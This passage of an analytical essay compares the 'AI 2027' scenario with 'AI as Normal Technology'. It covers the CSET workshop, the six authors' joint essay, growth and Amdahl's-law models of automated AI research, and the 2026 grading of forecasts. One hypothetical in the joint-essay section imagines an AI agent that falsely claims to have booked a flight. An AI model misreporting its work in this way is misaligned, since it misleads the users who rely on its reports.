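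This is a short takeoff, but not quite the kind that Yudkowsky expected. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to its critics, says that the curves in the team's model become extremely steep but have no sudden breaks. The team's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They were much less certain about 2027, when AI's contribution to research would begin to compound, and thought that year's events could plausibly unfold five times faster or slower. Until then the scenario is fairly ordinary. AI agents bungle simple tasks in 2025, and in 2026 the best public model resembles a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management.

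The year in the title was the team's most likely date, not their median. Lifland explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. Lifland also said that many of the story's details were individually unlikely. For example, the team had to give the AIs particular goals, and thought the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Checking whether each detail comes true is therefore a poor way to test the view behind the story.

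The opposing text, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They divide progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage takes time, and the early stages depend on lessons from the later ones. Electricity, for instance, did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

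Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two ways AI can learn. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round required cautious trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the important uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars. They also expect automation to take over AI research gradually. Even if automation made AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, they argue, the effects on the world would still be slow.

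In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman, who helped to organise the workshop described below, reduced Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge. Including a choice makes the view harder to test. If companies handed their most important decisions to AI in 2028 and it went badly, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that people had ignored their advice.

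### Looking for a crux in print

The two teams first tried to locate their disagreement by debating and by answering each other's essays. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, called recursive self-improvement the key point. It expected this loop, in which AI makes itself better at improving AI, to begin within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. They explained why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). In their view, the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Self-improvement was therefore not a crux for them. But they added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By their account, achieving it would be evidence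 against their thesis, although they didn't say how strong. Its absence would be weaker evidence in the short run, since the other team's ten-year window runs until 2035.

The AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to state a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. It had to guess from their comparison with electricity that they meant something like 50 to 100 years. Narayanan and Kapoor said 2027 would look much like 2025, but they declined to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045, saying that such forecasts make sense only within the AI Futures Project's worldview. That may be a reasonable way to think about policy, but it makes their view as hard to score as Yudkowsky's was in 2021.

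Narayanan and Kapoor did make two predictions that sound testable. They think AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe elections depend so much on chance that good forecasters are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. But they conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that people might already be near the limit there, so they wouldn't be very surprised if AI didn't do better. An AI that easily beat the best human teams would be more informative. Even then the two sides might argue over the result, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow the people to use simple automated tools and expect advances in AI to make human forecasters better too.

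The teams disagreed even about how quickly AI was already spreading. As evidence that it was spreading quickly, the AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They added that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. They also noticed that each side seemed to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more data came in. Because the two sides interpreted last year's figures so differently, a forecast about adoption can't settle much between them.

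### The workshop at Georgetown

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on AI R&D automation with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One aim was to find indicators that would show which path AI research was on. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported on the discussions in *When AI Builds AI*. Their co-authors included Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft and Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at the Pentagon's research agency. Kapoor and the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini also took part in the workshop.

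Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini later described the outcome in a note to a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The group had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and "were all quite surprised when the effort failed". Their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped, even though their views of the distant future differed greatly.

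Readers of the logs of Christiano and Yudkowsky's conversations would have been less surprised. Still, each of the two teams had only one member at the workshop, so the failure partly reflects what a few people could think of in a day and a half. Toner and colleagues describe a less harmonious meeting, where participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The groups often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed.

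According to the report, it would be hard to tell in advance which group is right, because each could argue that contrary evidence was temporary. For example, the leading models of 2025 had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress might see this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could answer that they only need better software for controlling a computer, after which their performance will quickly catch up with their underlying ability.

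The other example is the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. Someone who expects fast progress would see each newly automated task as speeding up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress could answer that AI is taking over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check. On that view, rapid progress on these tasks only means AI will reach the difficult ones sooner and get stuck there.

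Both replies rely on an auxiliary assumption, a further assumption that is needed to draw a testable prediction from a general view and can be blamed if the prediction fails. Both are reasonable, and either could be true. But someone who thinks poor software might hold AI back next year should allow for that in next year's forecast, not bring it up only after the forecast fails. Each reply also implies a forecast. If software was the problem, scores should jump soon after better software arrives. If AI has only been doing the easy tasks, its progress should slow noticeably on the messy ones. To make these forecasts testable, the participants would have had to say how soon the changes would come and how large they would be.

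One dispute at the workshop looks more promising as a test. Some participants found it obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at many other things. Others thought it would need a lot of costly data from each new field. The answer depends largely on how well AI can learn a task from few examples and how far simulation can replace real trial and error. Cotra and Narayanan had discussed the same question in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published earlier that year. Narayanan agreed that the speed limit would be in serious doubt if AI could learn from games and simulations how to handle open-ended tasks in the real world. Researchers can study this long before strong AI exists, and both sides know which view each result would favour.

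The participants agreed that better measurements would be valuable. Toner and colleagues recommended tracking, among other things, how AI handles long and messy tasks, whether it can learn new skills as it works, and how large a job researchers at AI companies are willing to delegate to it. But they knew of no benchmarks for the most demanding parts of research, such as choosing a direction, and warned that AI might show little progress on these until shortly before it could do everything.

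### The joint essay

After the workshop, Carlini drafted a statement of what the two teams agreed on. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor then revised it until all six were satisfied, and Asterisk published it in November 2025. The first five of its eleven points are mostly forecasts. The rest concern safety and policy, including support for independent audits and opposition to giving current AI control of critical systems.

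The forecasts depend on the idea of strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans in nearly everything. All six agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. People whose tasks AI takes over could usually move to other tasks, and automating one part of research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up but not dramatically. They also agreed that if it arrived within the next ten years, the world would not be normal at all.

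This is partly true by definition, since an AI that can do nearly everything leaves people with few other tasks to move to. The claim about research is more substantive, and it is in slight tension with *AI 2027*, where AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress while people still manage it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before it becomes strong AGI, according to a footnote that addresses this tension.

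In the essay, the six thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of 2025. The benchmarks range from exam questions to programming and machine learning research.

They also thought that AI might still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time, but won't book a flight to London by mistake. An AI might get lost on the website for no obvious reason, then claim to have booked a flight when it hadn't.

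All six thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought the world would probably look much the same early that year, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. By late 2026, AI's results in mathematics had already put this forecast in doubt.

Each side had its own reasons for accepting these forecasts:

| Shared forecast | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
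|---|---|---|
| AI is normal until strong AGI | Today's AI is an early sign of strong AGI, which will more likely than not come within ten years | Nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it needs feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks | Some of these scores are important evidence of how close AI R&D automation is | High scores don't mean that AI can easily do the underlying work |
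| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029 | Developers will plausibly fix this within five years, and probably within ten | Fixing it will probably take much longer |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | A far more important technology will follow very quickly | AI will spread at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies |

The disagreement over benchmarks matters most for testing the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their April essay that GPT-4's high score on the bar exam revealed very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge and leaves out much of what lawyers do. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three accept that a gap exists between scores and useful work, but think it is smaller. Since everyone expects scores to rise, high scores alone can't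 show who is right. Researchers would have to measure the gap itself, for example by giving professionals an AI product and observing what they achieve with it in realistic conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such studies, and wrote that those done so far had usually found modest benefits.

### How much the wording did

Some of the agreement comes from careful phrasing. The six say firmly that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks "in the next few years", but when they name a year, they say only that it is possible. Similarly, they say AI will "probably" still fail regularly at tasks people find simple, without giving a date. For the end of 2029, they say only that none of them "would be that surprised" if it couldn't reliably book a flight.

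Two people can call an event possible while giving it very different chances. Suppose one side gave the benchmark forecast 90% and the other gave it 45%. If AI met the deadline, the first side would gain one bit of evidence, as much as Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad bet. If AI missed it, the second side would gain about two and a half bits. The essay gives no percentages, but these hypothetical ones are consistent with everything the six signed.

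The word "probably" can cover an even larger disagreement. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, and the essay notes that they only barely agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo might have given an earlier arrival about 35%, and Narayanan and Kapoor might have given it 2%. If strong AGI came before 2029, the likelihood ratio would be 17.5 in Kokotajlo's favour, or more than four bits. If it didn't, the ratio would be 0.98 / 0.65 in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor, or about 0.6 bits. That is nearly five times what Christiano would have gained if no AI had won gold at the Olympiad. On these figures, whether strong AGI arrives before 2029 is a better test than the only bet to come out of the 2021 conversations, even though both teams signed the same sentence about it.

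But phrasing can't explain all of the agreement. *AI 2027* described unreliable agents and slow adoption in its early chapters, months before anyone tried to write a joint statement. The workshop participants also had good reason to look for disagreements, and were surprised to find few.

Some opinions had also changed. When the scenario came out in April, the three medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 gave strong AGI at least an even chance of arriving before 2029, so he could not consistently have signed the forecast then. By November all three had moved their dates two to four years later because of recent events and improvements to their forecasting model. Even allowing for the vague wording of that question, the two teams were closer on it than in the spring.

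### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can resolve the disagreement by taking a position halfway between the two texts. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that each text presents a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology changes society, so anyone who mixes the two risks contradiction. For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly.

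In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. They found this strange. They expect AI to change the world slowly even if its abilities grow quickly, so they didn't think a weak model supported their view or that a breakthrough would undermine it.

This is right about Narayanan and Kapoor's view taken alone, but not when it is compared with the view of Kokotajlo's team, which depends on rapid progress in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on such progress, so a disappointing model is more likely if they are right, and should move an undecided reader a little towards them. One product release is weak evidence, but readers who shifted slightly after GPT-5 had not necessarily misunderstood the essay.

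The two worldviews may also be easier to combine than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They say their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. Someone could believe that AI will spread slowly but prove hard to control. Toner and colleagues describe another intermediate case, in which companies fully automate AI research but still lack the data to make their systems useful elsewhere. Kokotajlo's team would then have been right about AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor about the rest of the economy, at least for a while.

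When the joint essay appeared, a reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay doesn't answer that question, but it says that the world needs measures that can distinguish the two futures before they arrive, and that the two sides were working together to create some.

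## How two models can match for years and then diverge

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky expected much the same from the next few years but very different things afterwards, as did the two teams in 2025. Some of this agreement came from careful wording, but it might have remained even with exact numbers, because two growth models can give nearly the same figures for years before they diverge.

### Two curves

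Suppose a measure of AI progress starts at 1 and initially grows by about 10% a year. On one view, it keeps growing at that rate, so after t years it reaches exp(0.1t). On the other view, better AI speeds up AI research, so whenever the measure doubles, its growth rate doubles too. It then follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10), which goes to infinity at year 10. Both curves are illustrations, not forecasts.

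| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Expected evidence from one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.002 bits |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 0.2 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.7 bits |
| 7 | 2.01 | 3.33 | 18 bits |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | over 100 bits |

The last column assumes a measurement error of about 10% (a standard deviation of 0.1 in the natural logarithm). If d is the gap between the logarithms of the two curves and σ is that standard deviation, one reading should provide d² / (2σ² ln 2) bits of evidence for whichever curve is right. At year 3 the gap is 0.057, and an undecided observer would reach odds of only about 1.2 to one in favor of the right curve. At year 5 the gap is 0.193, and the odds would be more than six to one.

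Halving the error would quadruple the evidence, to about 0.9 bits at year 3. Four readings instead of one would do the same if their errors were independent. Errors are often correlated, though, because developers target benchmarks, which can inflate all the scores at once. Starting earlier would help little, since readings at years 1 and 2 would together add only 0.04 bits.

The example also assumes everyone knows the starting growth rate. Someone who believed in exponential growth and saw 1.43 at year 3 could decide the rate had been 11.9% all along. That curve reaches 1.81 at year 5, so a reading then would provide 0.7 bits instead of 2.7. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both extrapolated trends, might well have made this adjustment.

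*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses the general rule behind these curves, dA/dt = kAⁿ, where A is the level of AI and n sets how strongly A affects its own growth. When n is 1, growth is exponential. When n is above 1, A goes to infinity in a finite time. The hyperbola in the table has an n of 2, and a curve with n closer to 1 would be much harder to detect. If n were 1.1 and the starting level were the same, A would go to infinity only after 100 years. At year 10 it would be 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential, and a reading would still provide only about 0.2 bits.

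Nothing real is likely to go to infinity, and the paper treats the infinity as a sign that the model must fail before then. It also notes that feedback takes time, because developers have to finish one improvement before it can help with the next. If each round took one year, the rule behind the hyperbola would put A at 1.37 in year 3, 4.3 in year 9 and 6.1 in year 10. Growth would still be faster than exponential, but A could reach infinity only if the time per round shrank quickly towards zero.

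People also have to agree on a scale. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Two people who use different scales for AI could look at the same record and disagree about the shape of the curve.

### Four models of automated research

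Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how AI R&D automation works, and their different views could imply curves like these. Toner and colleagues describe four models of what might happen.

In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of the research. This raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then multiplies it by 10, 100, and then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate, but faster progress soon overcomes the difficulty. In the fizzle model, AI also does a growing share of the research, but the results aren't enough to drive further gains, so its abilities level off fairly early.

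The third model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about how much a system gains when only part of it becomes faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half the work ten times faster, research goes only 1.8 times faster overall, because the other half still takes people as long as before. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research goes at most ten times faster. For example, AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still have to devise new research programmes and operate the data centres.

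In the expanding pie model, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

Amdahl's formula helps explain why an explosion would be hard to recognise early. If AI does its share of the work instantly, research doubles in speed when that share reaches 50%, doubles again at 75%, and doubles again at 87.5%. Until the share reaches 90%, research is equally fast in a world where AI will eventually do everything and a world where its share will stop at 90%. When the share reaches 99% in the first world, research there will be 100 times as fast as it was without AI, compared with ten times in the second.

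| Model | What people would see early | What they would see only late |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more of the research, and progress speeds up modestly | The speed-up keeps growing as the last human tasks disappear |
| Fizzle | The same | AI does most of the research, but its abilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | The same, mainly in coding and running experiments | Researchers spend nearly all their time on a few tasks AI can't do, and the speed-up stops growing |
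| Expanding pie | The same, while researchers take up new kinds of work | AI can do everything on the old list of tasks, but progress still depends on people |

In the expanding-pie scenario, new kinds of human work should appear soon after AI takes over the old ones, and their appearance is probably the best early clue. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking which tasks AI research involves. A fixed list would be misleading, because AI could complete it in an explosion too.

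Another proposed test is to time AI's progress from engineering to conducting experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting strategy. The time AI takes between the earlier stages may give some idea of when it will reach the last. Hiring could provide another clue, since a company that dismissed junior engineers but kept recruiting scientists would probably be expecting to automate engineering first. But in a fast takeoff, AI could sideline the staff before the company changed its hiring.

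### What the outcome depends on

Economists have tried to reduce these possibilities to a few quantities. Many of their models start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of technology falls over time.

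Automation changes this because more efficient AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. L then grows in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. The growth rate keeps rising if λ is larger than β and keeps falling if it is smaller. When the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1, each doubling of total research effort more than doubles AI's efficiency, which is more than enough to double the effort again.

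Researchers estimate the returns by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The paper lists other estimates, including 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models, so the evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a fizzle.

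If the true returns are close to 1, it will take a long time to tell whether they are above or below it. Suppose β is 1 and AI does all the research. While AI became ten times as efficient, the growth rate would rise by about 17% with returns of 1.07 and fall by about 15% with returns of 0.93. The first curve eventually goes to infinity and the second keeps slowing down forever, but they would be easy to confuse in noisy data.

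Tadepalli argues that efficiency alone is not enough for an explosion. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly, because these limit how fast research can go. If doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, Amdahl's law applies, and research can go at most ten times its original speed when AI can do 90% of the tasks. With Tadepalli's preferred estimate of how far tasks can substitute for each other, the limit is about 370 times. A fairly technical assumption can therefore determine whether the last tenth of tasks slows research much.

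To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining human work. About half of the increase in task length came from better software and the rest from more computing power. The resulting estimate of returns on capability is 3.45, above the required 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

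Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the simulations reflect only the spread of the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

The computing power needed for experiments could be the main bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. This elasticity of substitution is above 1 if companies can readily replace one with the other, which would make an intelligence explosion plausible. It is below 1 if they need both, and AI research would then run short of computing power however many AI researchers there were, unless improving AI somehow became easier as AI got better.

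One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had used much more computing power per employee. On a simple reading, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58, so labour is a good substitute. But researchers may need to run experiments almost as large as the latest models, which kept growing. The price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages, and with that price the estimate falls to −0.10, which is effectively zero. The same data support opposite conclusions about whether labour can replace computing power, depending on how large an experiment must be to be useful.

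The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, that 90% of its R&D computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

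Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. By their figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents arrived, about 60% of that threshold, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

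That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The calculation assumes that they become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. At that rate, the same formula would require a gain of only about 7% per point, which the current 9% already exceeds. In a 2026 METR note, two of the co-authors called the calibration very loose and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

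Other models include more quantities. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to the limits of software, because an explosion might run out of possible improvements. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds economic feedback, where extra output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

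### Measuring the mechanism

The results so far have been ambiguous. According to IFP, a think tank, Anthropic's benchmarking as of August 2026 showed AI improving faster than before, but Epoch AI's did not. Measuring how AI affects research might separate the views sooner.

The two curves from the start of the section show why. Suppose the hyperbola is right because AI drives research, so that using an AI half as good would halve the growth rate, and suppose it would make no difference on the exponential view. Researchers could then test the two views before the curves diverge, by comparing teams using the latest AI with teams using an older one. Even if the test had a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm, or an error of about 65%, it would provide about 1.4 bits of evidence at year 0. A much more accurate measurement of progress at year 3 would provide 0.2 bits.

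Real tests would be less decisive. Comparing two AIs on today's problems would show how much the better one helps, but not β, the rate at which problems get harder. AI might be very useful in both an explosion and a fizzle, and the difference would lie in β.

Tadepalli's analysis suggests that efficiency growth is the most useful input to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency growth therefore looks like an excellent crux, at least for people who accept the model. But estimates from Tadepalli's four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The highest is based on the falling price of running AI, and the lowest counts only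 improvements that work equally well in small and large models. Researchers first need to agree on how to measure efficiency growth.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give their research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to measure how much each input contributes. This would be expensive, but AI could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

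A careful experiment could still miss a bottleneck that hasn't appeared yet. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test some improvements before designing others. Most growth models ignore this limit, and past data may reveal little about it because companies have rarely had enough researchers for it to matter.

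Trammell describes three possibilities once very large numbers of AI agents are doing research. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. All three are consistent with the same history. Trammell proposes telling them apart by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

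Even a clear acceleration might be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI may help with only some of the algorithms that training requires. If the code that runs calculations on chips is already 50% efficient, for instance, AI can at most double its speed. Progress might accelerate while AI made that improvement and slow down afterwards, so anyone extrapolating from measurements taken during the acceleration would wrongly predict an explosion.

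Despite these difficulties, measuring the mechanism can provide evidence before the growth curves separate. But each measurement tests a claim about one part of the process, and people will learn from it only if they agree on how that part affects the rest.

A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree about the future of AI can sometimes agree on what a particular development would imply. Eight experts on AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, while ten superforecasters gave 8%. When they supposed that AI had outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap disappeared, though with so few participants the exact numbers don't mean much.

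The two groups disagreed about what would happen outside the laboratories. For each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast did not close the gap. The superforecasters thought physical barriers and human intervention would probably prevent such effects even with AGI, and an experiment on AI research wouldn't measure either of these.

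## 2026: shared forecasts come due and new measures are tried

By late 2026, people could compare many 2025 forecasts with what had happened. AI progress was at first behind the schedule in *AI 2027* but later exceeded almost everyone's expectations, especially in mathematics. Researchers tried several measures that might show which of the two teams was closer to right.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that, overall, AI had progressed through the end of 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario.

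The number depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first to stop that subject from dominating. If every prediction counts equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median 84%.

Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading company was two months ahead or less, a closer race than in the scenario, where the lead is three to nine months.

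One prediction received two grades because the team's published graph contained an error. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the team's forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

The scenario depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and its grade on that measure was only 17%. Newman cited this figure on Second Thoughts as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was far behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the low grade mainly reflected a correction to their starting point. They had written the scenario before METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them.

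Suppose the forecast had been that AI would speed up research by 10% at the start of the scenario and 20% by the end of the year, and the true figures were 2% and 12%. The speedup would have grown by 10 percentage points, as predicted. But measured from the predicted starting point of 10%, it would have grown by only 2 points, a fifth of the predicted gain. I think this is a fair defence of the forecast, though it also means nobody knew how much AI was speeding up research, the scenario's central quantity, when the scenario began.

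In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The update also dropped some older predictions from the average, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which may explain part of the increase. The scenario's chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate than its chapter on early 2026. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign that this had happened.

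These grades mostly measure timing. As a reader on Second Thoughts pointed out, *AI 2027* tells two stories. Life goes on much as usual until early 2027 in the first, and everything changes at once in the second. The first could come true without the second, and the grades cover only the first, which Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept.

Newman had written that the two views' predictions don't diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean nobody could get evidence before then. He expected plenty of evidence but worried that people wouldn't change their minds because none of it would be obvious. Newman agreed he had overstated the point and changed "do not diverge" to "do not diverge much".

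### Almost everyone expected too little

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored the forecasts of a wider group over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been on the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel since August 2025 and was usually more bullish than the other forecasters.

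| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
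| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, but it too sometimes underestimated the pace of change. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd attributes the errors to uncertainty about which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the new trend would last. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. This matters for anyone who hopes to settle disagreements by extending trends, because two people can both commit to doing so, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did, and still disagree about where the trend starts.

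The AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 helps to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Most people correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

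### New science before 2029

The joint essay's forecast about scientific discovery soon looked doubtful. In the version Asterisk published, all six signatories expected that AIs in early 2029 would probably "not be able to independently discover new science".

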